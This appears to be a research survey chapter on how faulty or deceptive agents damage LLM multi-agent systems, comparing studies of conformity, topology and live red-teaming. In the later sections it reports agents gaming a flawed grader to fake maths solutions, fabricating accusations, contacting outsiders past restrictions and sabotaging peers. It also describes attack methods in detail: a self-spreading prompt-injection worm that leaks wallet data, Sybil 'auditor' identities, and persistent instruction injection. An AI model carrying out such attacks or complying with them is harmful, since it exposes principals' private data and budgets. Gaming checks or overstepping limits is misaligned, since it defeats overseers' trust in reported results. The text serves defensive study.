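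Being able to check an answer helps only if the agent does it. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into those where an answer can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, and those that depend on recall. When the models had to answer at once, they kept 71% of their right answers in the first group and 76% in the second. When they reasoned first, they kept 78% in the first group, while the figure for the second barely changed. This difference between subjects may also explain why debate helped more often with school mathematics than with common-sense questions in Wynn and colleagues' experiments.

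I think this explanation and the previous one are connected. An agent that can't check a claim has to rely on its peers, so their agreement is the best evidence it has. Training to please probably makes agents more likely to give way, particularly when a user or a superior is pressing them.

### The cost of standing firm

Making honest agents more stubborn helps them resist a saboteur, but it also makes it harder for them to agree with each other. In the worked example, raising *g* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the figure for five honest agents from 0.64 to 0.17, well out of the saboteur's reach.

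Suppose there is no saboteur, and three of the five honest agents start out certain of Tuesday and two certain of Wednesday. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the three settle at 0.37 and the two at 0.45. All five now lean towards Tuesday, so the group can book it. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they settle at 0.22 and 0.67, and the vote is still three to two. A group that decides by majority can still book Tuesday, but one that needs everybody's consent is stuck. In this example, the honest agents can both withstand a saboteur and settle their own disagreement only if their stubbornness is between 0.17 and 0.2.

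Conformity can be useful because it helps a group agree. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports experiments by De Marzo's team on how large a group of agents can get before it stops agreeing. With most models, agents followed the majority less as the group grew, until the group split into factions. Groups of the strongest models stayed in agreement even with more than a thousand agents.

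Stubborn agents also fail to correct their own mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo gave models questions they had got wrong, along with four peers who agreed on the right answer, and tested five instructions meant to make models less conformist. Every instruction that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them worse at accepting corrections. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect, saved an extra 7.9% of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3% of corrections. They wrote one instruction specifically to avoid this, telling the model to judge each answer on its merits and favour neither its own nor the majority's, but it had the same problem.

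This makes sense if the model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. It then can't tell a wrong peer from a right one, so an instruction can only make it trust all of them less. Having the model reason first was the only method that improved both figures, raising the rate of keeping right answers by 7.2 points and the rate of accepting corrections by 9.6. It improved both only in subjects where the models could work out the answer. The peers in these tests gave a single scripted message, and a longer exchange might give an honest agent more to judge by.

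### Training for both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by training models instead of instructing them. They had two small language models discuss trivia questions, with one trying to persuade the other, and generated several replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply on whether it was right and whether it led to right answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should give way. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of case.

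The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on a new set of trivia conversations. In half of them, the other speaker argued against a right answer, and in the other half it corrected a wrong one.

| Training | Right answer under attack (% correct) | Wrong answer being corrected (% correct) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Only to accept | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
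| Only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

The model trained only to resist almost never accepted a correction. It was also no better than the untrained model at defending right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Training on cases of both resisting and accepting made the model better at accepting corrections and at defending right answers.

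Balanced training also improved the model's performance in a team. Without it, a 70B model discussing trivia with a weaker 8B model scored about 75% as a pair if the weaker model answered first and 69% if the stronger one did, because the model that answered first was also the first to be influenced by the other. With balanced training for the 70B model, the pair scored about 75% and 73%, respectively.

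This probably doesn't contradict Hussain and Nielbo's finding that a model can't resist bad persuasion without also resisting good persuasion. Training can teach a model to make better use of what it knows, which a short instruction apparently can't. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when a balanced 8B model changed its answer. It switched when it considered the other answer likely and its own unlikely, and how confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The model could often recognise a right answer it had failed to produce.

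That works for trivia, where the model has read about the subject during training. It would help much less with a false report that John's seminar is off this week, since the model knows nothing about the seminar and both versions are plausible. Hussain and Nielbo expect that letting an agent look something up would improve both resistance and openness, even where reasoning can't, but they have not tested this. In the staff meeting, looking it up would mean asking whoever runs the seminar.

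## What decides how much damage a faulty agent does?

An agent that can't check a claim may still be safe if the group is set up so that another member checks it. The same faulty agent can therefore do much more damage in one group than in another. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by putting one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems.

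AutoTransform and AutoInject are two methods of making agents faulty for experiments. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages before they reach the other agents. By default, it corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message. An agent altered by AutoTransform resembles a malicious one, while AutoInject's effect is closer to that of an incompetent agent, which will fix an error if another agent points it out.

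The six systems have three kinds of structure:

- Linear: work passes in one direction, as on an assembly line. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
- Flat: agents exchange messages in both directions. Camel pairs a "user" that gives instructions with an "assistant" that carries them out, and in SPP one model plays two to five characters.
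- Hierarchical: some agents discuss the problem and a higher-level agent oversees them. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a planner, a solver and a critic.

The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, 100 translations, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | GPT-4o, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average drop |
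| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

The three structures did about equally well without a faulty agent, so a lower starting score doesn't explain why the hierarchical systems lost less. But the systems also differ in size, and the faulty agent made up half of the group in Camel and a fifth of it in MetaGPT. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so the comparison on the other three tasks includes only one linear system and one flat system.

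Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which four agents worked on the arithmetic problems and only the links between them changed. With a leader coordinating three workers, accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on how one agent was made faulty. With all four agents connected to each other, it fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. The team with a leader again lost less accuracy, but with 50 problems the difference between the losses is only one or two answers.

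Both GPT models are old, and the ranking only partly held on other models. With Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical systems again lost the least, 9 points under AutoTransform and 21 under AutoInject. Linear systems lost more than flat ones under AutoTransform (62 points versus 38) but less under AutoInject (35 versus 40). With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, hierarchical systems lost 18 points on arithmetic under AutoTransform and 4 under AutoInject, while linear ones lost up to 64.

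### When does a hierarchy protect?

Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent with limiting the damage, because it sees several versions of the same answer. In MAD, the judge sees two debaters' arguments on the same question, so an error by one stands out. In a linear system, the tester sees only one program, and no other agent checks the work unless the designer adds an inspector.

This explanation implies that the agent at the top must be sound and that several agents below it must be doing the same subtask. The main experiments always met the first condition, because the faulty agent was a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the agent that gave the final answer.

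*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) shows what can happen when the second condition fails. It studies Mixture of Agents, which combines language models in layers. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final agent combines the results. In one test, the final agent had to answer questions about a story it could not read, and the researchers divided the story among the other agents. The final agent answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without help and 92.8% when the other agents were all honest. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, its score fell to 44.3%.

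The final agent still heard from two honest agents in that layer, so having several advisers was not enough to protect it. The agents had read different parts of the story, which made it hard to tell a lie from something only one of them had seen. This was the most severe case Wolf and colleagues found. When they tested ordinary chatbot questions, which every agent could see in full, one deceptive agent reduced the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's from 49.2% to 37.9%. That eliminated the gain from combining the models.

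*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two coding tools. In one, the coordinating agent trusted a single verifier. That verifier had followed a planted instruction to loosen a file's permissions, then reported that all was well. In the other, the coordinator compared reports from four agents, and the files stayed safe. But none of those four had followed the planted instruction, so there was no harm for the comparison to catch.

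A hierarchy may not help at all when information goes missing. In later experiments, Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages in flat, linear and hierarchical groups. The flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, the linear groups 3.3% and the hierarchical groups 3.2%. Almost all of the difference came from faults in the last handover of evidence, where the flat groups had a second route. The experiments tested faults in messages, but an agent that goes offline before sending its evidence leaves its colleagues in much the same position.

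A higher-level agent that compares reports can also discard the one that matters. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tracked a marked piece of information through groups of honest agents. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, the marker travelled nearly the whole way when all the agents could message each other directly, but half of the way on average when several branches met at one agent. The merging agent often dropped details that only one branch had supplied. If only John's agent reports that the seminar room is closed on Tuesday, a coordinator that looks for agreement may leave that out.

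### Do more links spread more harm?

The linear systems did worst in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but a chain did best in an experiment that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *NetSafe*. They placed one agent that argued for false answers among five honest agents running on GPT-4o mini. Every agent answered the same question, then repeatedly read its neighbours' answers and revised its own. The table shows the percentage of the honest agents' answers that were right in the first and tenth rounds.

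| Network | True-or-false facts | Common sense | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 93 → 84 | 65 → 65 | 87 → 84 |
| Ring | 94 → 78 | 64 → 61 | 87 → 84 |
| Tree | 94 → 75 | 63 → 57 | 88 → 83 |
| Star | 95 → 67 | 64 → 54 | 87 → 85 |
| All-to-all | 94 → 80 | 64 → 58 | 87 → 86 |

The two kinds of chain have little in common. In MetaGPT, each agent does a different job and passes on the result, so a coder's mistake ends up in the group's only program. In the chain that Yu and colleagues used, every agent had its own answer to the whole question, messages went both ways, and the saboteur sat at one end with only one neighbour.

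Yu and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. The all-to-all group had the most links, yet it came second on facts and first on mathematics. The star, with the saboteur at its centre, did badly on two of the three tests. According to the paper's connectivity figures, this star was actually a wheel, in which each outer agent can also message the two next to it. An outer agent therefore heard three peers, one of them the saboteur, while an agent in the all-to-all group heard five. A saboteur's share of what each agent hears may matter more than the number of links.

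Links can also reduce the damage. *ResMAS* (2026) studied agents that fail at random and found that groups became more resilient as they gained members and links. Such agents don't try to persuade the others, and each extra link gives the others another source to turn to, which would explain the apparent conflict with *NetSafe*.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this, and it seems to matter most for whether agents believe something false. When Yu and colleagues repeated the facts test with Claude 3 Haiku, the chain ended at 29% and the star at 9%. The chain was still best and the star still worst, but all the groups did far worse than with GPT-4o mini. When Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a false belief, 18% of later messages relied on it with GPT-4.1 mini and 40% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Structure made a statistically significant difference only with Llama. Structure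 seems to matter most for whether information arrives. When messages were lost, switching to a flat structure rescued 19–27% of Zhou and colleagues' failed runs, whereas switching the model rescued at most 4.5%.

### The faulty agent's position

A faulty agent that gives instructions probably does more harm than one that follows them. Camel solved 62% of the programming problems with no faulty agent, 29% with a faulty assistant and 25% with a faulty "user", the agent that instructs the assistant. MetaGPT solved 50% with no faulty agent, 27% with a faulty coder and 22% with a faulty product manager. In each system, the gap between the two positions is only seven or eight problems, so either gap could be due to chance.

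Huang and colleagues also made two of AgentVerse's agents faulty at once. Under AutoTransform, AgentVerse solved 14% of the arithmetic problems when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2% when the solver and planner were faulty. Under AutoInject, the figures were 14% and 12%, a difference of one problem.

None of these tests made the top agent in a hierarchy the only faulty one, so the 5.5-point drop doesn't show what happens when the judge is faulty. A faulty judge can announce a wrong answer without arguing for it. The staff meeting had the same weakness whenever Professor Alvarez's agent chose the time alone, because nobody else could have noticed a deliberately bad choice.

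A central position matters less if it carries no authority. When Yu and colleagues moved the saboteur from the centre of the star to its edge, the honest agents' final accuracy on common-sense questions rose by only two points, from 53.5% to 55.5%. Each honest agent still had its own answer, and the saboteur could not decide for them.

In Wolf and colleagues' layered system, the effect of position depended on whether the deceptive agents took honest agents' answers into account. When they did, three deceptive agents caused less damage in the second layer than in the first, because some correct information still got through. When they ignored those answers, they caused more damage in the second layer, where the final agent read their messages directly.

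An agent's place in the speaking order also matters. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, found that an adversary had the most influence when agents spoke one after another from the start. It had the least when all the agents answered at once and read the replies in the next round, which gave each agent time to form its own view. The adversary also had less influence if it began only after the honest agents had agreed.

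### The task

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), comparing answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). As with Xie and colleagues' teams, this is probably because one error can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase is still mostly right.

The scoring also favoured translation. Programs either passed their tests or failed, but a language model rated each translation by its similarity to a correct one. When AutoTransform made a lone GPT-3.5 agent faulty, its programming score fell from 58.4 to 3.9, while its translation score stayed at 68.4. Either the agent made no errors when translating or the rating didn't detect them, so the small drop for translation is weak evidence that groups cope well with translation errors.

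In *NetSafe*, groups were least vulnerable on mathematics and most vulnerable on simple facts. This fits the earlier finding that agents give in when they can't work out an answer themselves. Huang and colleagues' arithmetic problems were designed to mislead, which may be why their groups lost more on them.

The two studies that included prejudice had conflicting results. In *NetSafe*, by Yu and colleagues, honest agents recognised stereotypes at least 99.8% of the time by the last round, even though a saboteur defended them. The stereotypes included "All men are terrible communicators", which is perhaps too crude to fool a modern model. Zhang and colleagues found groups more vulnerable on questions about bias than on exam and common-sense questions. Their index is 1 if no honest agent ever adopts the adversary's answer, and it is lower the more often and the earlier honest agents do. With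 one adversary and GPT-4.1 mini, it was 0.81 for exam and common-sense questions, 0.70 for bias and 0.67 for reasoning about long stories.

### The type and frequency of errors

Huang and colleagues used AutoInject to vary how many of the faulty agent's messages contained errors and how many lines in each of those messages were wrong. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved, averaged over the six systems on GPT-3.5. Without errors, the average was 65%.

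| Messages with errors | 20% of lines wrong | 40% of lines wrong | 60% of lines wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| 40% | 53 | not tested | not tested |
| 60% | 48 | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 39 | 30 | 23 |

They conclude that spreading errors over more messages does more damage than putting more errors into each one. But doubling either rate from 20% had the same effect, and a difference appeared only when the rates were tripled (48% against 54%). Three of the systems improved slightly when the share of wrong lines rose from 40% to 60%, probably because the other agents noticed that something was badly wrong and asked for corrections. A careful saboteur would therefore put a few errors in each of many messages.

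The kind of error matters for the same reason. The systems solved 48% of problems when given code with syntax errors and 39% when given code with semantic errors, which runs but does the wrong thing. Self-collaboration, which runs its programs, fell only from 76.2% to 75.6% with syntax errors but to 40.9% with semantic errors. The agents also trusted plain language too much. In one case, a system found a bug, then accepted the same faulty code when it came with a comment that the bug had been fixed.

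Some injected errors even improved the results, by up to 12.1% when MAD, running on GPT-3.5, compared chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. First, an obvious error makes the other agents ask for a second look, which can uncover older mistakes. In one run, Camel's assistant had written a Fibonacci program with a bug, and AutoInject added another. The other agent complained about the new bug, and the assistant fixed both. Second, an error can stop debating agents that run on the same model from repeating themselves. Most of the gains came from AutoInject, whose errors are easier to spot. Some gains may also be due to chance, since several of the tasks had only 50 to 100 questions.

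An agent does more harm when it knows the correct answer and argues against it than when it believes a wrong one. Wolf and colleagues found that agents told to argue against the correct answer, as well as for a wrong one, consistently did more damage than agents that were only given the wrong answer as if it were right.

### How many agents are faulty

More faulty agents do more harm, but their share of the group seems to matter at least as much as their number. Zhang and colleagues tested one or two adversaries with one to five honest agents. The table compares how many percentage points of accuracy groups with the same share of adversaries lost between the first and third rounds.

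| Model | 1 adversary, 1 honest | 2 adversaries, 2 honest | 1 adversary, 2 honest | 2 adversaries, 4 honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 59 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 47 | 32 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 41 | 31 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 14 | 47 | 5 | 14 |

For GPT-3.5, only the share of adversaries mattered. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama did somewhat better in the larger groups. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, mostly resisted one adversary but not two, perhaps because the second made the wrong answer look confirmed.

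*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for an outside attacker who knows only one member's model. The attacker uses a copy of that model to search for text that makes it defend a wrong answer even against a stubborn opponent. The group was asked to judge whether requests were harmful. It accepted harmful requests as safe 96.5% of the time when the targeted agent had one partner, 35% with five partners and 9% with a hundred.

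Part of the early fall may come from a change of rule, since pairs had to agree and larger groups voted. But when Liu and colleagues kept the known model at a third of the group, the attack's success rate didn't fall, and was 57.5% with three agents and 72.5% with fifteen. Making a group larger may therefore add little safety if it is filled with copies of one model. The partner's model mattered too. In pairs, the attack worked 96.5% of the time when the partner was Llama 3 but only 8% of the time when it was Vicuna, an older model. Success also rose with the number of members the attacker knew.

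Adding honest agents doesn't always help. In the opinion model above, a larger group's opinion shifts less, as long as its members are a little stubborn. In *NetSafe*, though, accuracy in the star network fell from 75% to 71% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The 5.5% drop for hierarchical systems can't be compared directly with the 29.7% drop that Yu and colleagues report for their star, because the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative to the starting score. Huang and colleagues use both kinds of figure. The drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems in their conclusion are relative losses on GPT-3.5 alone.

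The same result can look small or large depending on the comparison. In Wolf and colleagues' chatbot test, the score fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which is a loss of 11 points, 23% of the original score, or the entire benefit of using several models. The score measures how often a judge liked an answer, not how often the answer was right.

The studies also measure damage differently. Huang and colleagues scored the group's final output, while Yu and colleagues scored each honest agent and left out the saboteur. Liu and colleagues counted successful attacks, so a higher number means more damage. Scores can fall further on some tasks than on others, because guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false question and almost nothing on a programming problem. The faults differ too, from a saboteur that argues for ten rounds to a program that corrupts a fifth of the lines in a message.

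Comparisons within one study are safer, as long as only one factor changes. Testing whether a hierarchy would have protected the groups in *NetSafe* would require adding an honest judge to them while keeping the model, the questions and the saboteur the same.

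## What have tests on running networks of agents shown?

Most of the experiments so far put a few agents together for one task and ended when the task did. Agents that run for weeks remember earlier dealings, build up reputations and hold private information about their principals. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) on a live internal platform with more than 100 such agents.

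Each agent on the platform acted for a human and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for that person. The agents posted on a public forum, sent each other direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods for a currency. They also voted on each other's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. To discourage spam, the platform limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. The agents had been talking to each other for weeks when the attacks began.

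### A message that kept circulating

The researchers wrote an ordinary message designed to spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine through software flaws. They framed the message as a relay game and told the receiving agent to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the same instructions to another agent of its choice. They sent it once, to one agent in a test group of six.

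All six agents disclosed the data and passed the message on. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, then kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit their limits on actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which were charged to the victims' principals. The worm could therefore stall work as well as steal data, because an agent that uses its budget on a game may have nothing left for its principal's tasks.

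Each agent chose which agent to message next, so even the attacker didn't know the route in advance. Each agent saw only the message it received from one agent and the message it sent to another. Only someone with a record of all the messages could see that they formed a circle, or how many principals had lost data.

Still, each agent probably had enough evidence to refuse to take part without seeing the whole network, although measuring the damage required that wider view. Each could see from the start that it was giving away wallet data. From the second lap onwards, each was also receiving instructions it had already carried out, and the platform gave agents a lasting memory.

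### An accusation with 299 comments

In another test, the attacker wanted to discredit one agent without being seen to do it. It got a second agent with a good reputation to post a false warning on the forum that the target was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add invented support.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the warning wrote 108, and the other 41 averaged between four and five each. Some agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker had prompted some of the early comments, so fewer than 42 agents joined in unprompted, but Microsoft Research describes the number of prompted agents as small.

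Forum readers saw a warning from a respected colleague, backed by a growing number of witnesses. Agents often treat agreement as evidence, so the warning appeared well supported. The attacker had made its requests in private messages, and each agent it approached knew only about its own conversation. The public thread contained no trace of the attacker.

A reputation system is supposed to deter false accusations by putting the accuser's own score at risk. This attacker risked someone else's score, because the warning was posted by an agent whose principal had neither written nor approved it.

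### Three auditors who vouched for each other

A cautious agent looks for a second source before it acts. The researchers exploited this habit with Sybil identities, which appear independent but are run by one party. The attacker needed only the normal sign-up to register three agents with official-sounding names. All three wrote to the same victim about a fictitious audit, each in different wording, and each named the other two as auditors who could confirm the story.

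Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, a possible sign that they were not independent auditors. It replied with the names of five agents it had been writing to privately, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps and message counts. Another agent worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the attacker could keep influencing it after the conversation ended.

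To the victim, three accounts with one owner look the same as three accounts with different owners. Whoever handles registration could connect them, but only if the platform checks who is behind each account. The victim did have one clue, because the auditors themselves had told it whom to ask. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* made much the same mistake when they checked Andy's identity by writing to the suspect account. Asking somebody the agent already knew, such as its own principal, would have been safer.

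### Harmless questions

An attacker can also work through an agent that is only trying to help. In the fourth test, the attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The first agent wrote its own warm introduction and questionnaire rather than forwarding the attacker's message. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent relayed all of it to the attacker.

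The agent that gave up the information received only questions from what appeared to be a friendly colleague. The intermediary could identify who had set the task, but at first nothing indicated that the task was anything other than onboarding. It might have recognized the task as suspect once medical details arrived. A filter that searches for copies of a known malicious message would have missed this attack because the intermediary had completely rewritten the request.

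In the calendar experiment by Chugh and colleagues, students' agents each asked the professor's agent about one weekday. In every run, with both combinations of models, the professor's agent disclosed when the professor was available and also named the events on the calendar. The adversary behind the questions reconstructed the full week in only 30% of runs with one combination and 60% with the other, mostly because other agents made mistakes when they reported, relayed or recorded the answers.

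Alvarez's agent was better placed than the victims on Microsoft's platform because it received all the questions and could have noticed that together they covered the week. It couldn't see that all the answers went to the same person. But even without detecting the scheme, it could have limited the damage by sharing only what each request required. A student who wants a meeting on Tuesday at 15:00 needs to know that the time is free, but doesn't need to know what the professor is doing at 14:00.

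The same experiment included the student who tried to have someone invited to a gathering without revealing who was behind it. When the intermediary ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it invited the target in 20% of runs but never kept the student's involvement secret. An attacker who works through an intermediary therefore also depends on it to keep the attacker's role secret. It's unclear whether the intermediary was protecting the target or was just careless with the secret.

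### Agents that refused

Some agents on Microsoft's platform recognized that the audit was false. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the messages "social engineering by consensus". These agents had no more information than the ones that complied, but they didn't accept agreement among strangers as proof. Microsoft Research says that "many" agents complied and "a subset" resisted but gives no numbers, so we can't tell how common this caution was.

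A few agents also became watchful without anyone asking them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it began to post regular warnings about suspicious content. After the attacks started a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up the norm before they met any attack.

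Like the false accusation, the manifesto spread because one agent posted it and others read and repeated it. A forum like this seems to amplify whatever attracts attention, whether or not it is true or useful. The shared wording suggests that the manifesto caused some of the refusals. But there was no network without a manifesto for comparison, and agents that had already been through an attack may also have learned from that attack.

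Another experiment makes the effect more plausible. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026) describes work by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues on ideas that agents pass on to each other. The researchers developed these ideas with a simple evolutionary algorithm and introduced them to agents that shared a coding project or met briefly in a chain. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, though some did spread. A warning in the instructions presumably influences an agent more than a forum post does, so the two results aren't quite the same. Warnings can also slow honest groups down, as they did in the number game.

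### How much can a single case prove?

*Agents of Chaos* reports similar evidence from a smaller network. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had an email account, permanent storage and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instructions.

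Besides Ash and the "constitution" that an outsider kept rewriting, the study's eleven cases include agents getting into wasteful loops, passing unsafe practices on to each other, and spreading libel among themselves. Loops and false accusations also occurred on Microsoft's platform. Since the two teams used different models and software, these problems are probably not limited to one system. Some attacks failed, including one in which agents coordinated with each other about a suspicious request to browse their configuration files.

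However, humans initiated most of what the agents did, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents were free to act unprompted but rarely did, even when their owners told them to. The study therefore provides more evidence about how agents respond to people who provoke them than about how a network behaves when left alone.

The researchers rightly point out that showing a weakness often takes "only a single concrete counterexample", which is a good reason to do this kind of work. If a company believes that its agents would never forward a stranger's instructions, one worm is enough to prove it wrong. But the company still wouldn't know how often this would happen. Red-teamers choose promising targets, adjust their attacks and write up the interesting results. Their case study could look the same whether an attack worked once in fifty attempts or every time.

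The six agents in the worm test illustrate the problem. Even six successes in six independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The worm result is weaker evidence than that, because all six agents belonged to one chain that began with one message.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment called AgentWorm, which used unmodified agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. A single message could get an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its startup file, carry them out after a restart and pass them to agents it hadn't encountered before. The whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. The success rate was 82% when the instructions arrived in a malicious add-on.

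With that many trials, the margin of error due to chance is about two percentage points. But the 63% applies only to those agents, with those settings, on an isolated test system. The probability that an agent in an office will catch a worm this year could differ, because it also depends on how many people try to spread one.

The repetitions also showed that blocking the harmful command didn't necessarily stop the worm from spreading. An agent could carry its instructions and pass them on without doing visible damage, then become harmful later if the agent's permissions changed.

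### Eight simulated towns

Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes Emergence World 2, a simulation by the New York startup Emergence AI. The company built eight copies of a small town, each with ten agents that had the same profiles and more than 120 tools. In seven of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, while the eighth had a mixture of models. Agents needed credits to keep running, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that had none for 24 hours. They could earn credits by doing work that the community voted to recognise, or steal them.

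Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, as Inc. Russia reports. The town on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day because all ten agents had run out of energy. The other seven faced three attacks:

- From day 4, messages promised free credits to agents that ran some code. The code actually served the attacker.
- On day 10, a forged memo from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut down advanced AI, including the towns.
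- On day 13, a search tool appeared that let any agent read the others' private diaries. The researchers openly described it as the product of a hack.

No town withstood all three. In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, an agent correctly identified the credit scam within minutes, and the community received a warning. The same agent later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money. Another used the attacker's code to raise its own balance, and three days later burned down the bank because it believed this would create new money. The town's funds ended up in the attacker's accounts. The outside attack had turned residents into faulty agents, and some of their neighbours encountered the scam through them rather than through the original message.

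None of the towns cleaned up after the attack. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again 46 hours after the campaign had ended, when the page was already offline. Techno-Science notes that someone who checked just after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

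The forged memo shows how hard it can be to correct a falsehood once a group has acted on it. Agents in every town reacted to the memo before checking it. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment 78 minutes later, and later voted unanimously to dissolve its bank. In the DeepSeek town, agents established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and one published a correction. Over the next five days, the town's agents still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the correction.

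The correction worked much less well than the privacy manifesto on Microsoft's platform. This may be because the manifesto gave agents something to do when a suspicious request arrived, whereas to accept the correction they had to drop a story already in their memories and plans.

Agents searched the leaked diaries more in some towns than in others. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, but one agent ran 140 of them, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical resident did. In the GPT-5.5 town, agents ran eleven searches, all to check what had leaked about themselves, and none read another agent's notes. Six minutes after the leak, one resident publicly promised not to look for blackmail material, and another offered a reward for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a vote or decision.

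The Claude town also came close to a standstill without an attacker. Its agents decided they needed to contact humans outside the simulation, and four people answered them. The researchers needed several rounds of restrictions to stop the contact. The agents then concluded that their remaining work was pointless and took a collective "vow of silence". Messages between them then fell by about 81%, according to Inc. Russia.

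These results are not a sound basis for ranking the models. Apart from the mixed town, there was only one town per model, and a single unusual agent could change the course of a whole town. A second Gemini town might have kept its bank. The researchers also supplied the tools for theft and arson, in an environment they had designed to expose weaknesses. Emergence concludes that protection belongs in the system around an agent and not in the agent's judgement, and it sells AI services to businesses based on that conclusion. But the data are public, so other researchers can check them.

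### Incidents that nobody staged

In all these tests, researchers set out to cause trouble. A more natural case comes from an account of a Google DeepMind research run, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems and shared their findings in a common library. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered a flaw in the program that graded the answers. A trick for exploiting it spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

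Some agents were reluctant at first, but they adopted the trick under competitive pressure. The false solutions came almost twice as fast as the real ones, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder. Nobody had told prover-theta to cheat, and it could not have spoiled the joint result without the flawed grader, the shared library and other agents willing to copy it.

It can be hard to tell which agent is at fault. In an Anthropic test, also described by IBTimes UK, three Claude agents received conflicting instructions for a shared coding project and did not know about each other. They escalated to what the researchers called sabotage, although some later negotiated truces. Each was following its own instructions, so each could reasonably have regarded the others as faulty.

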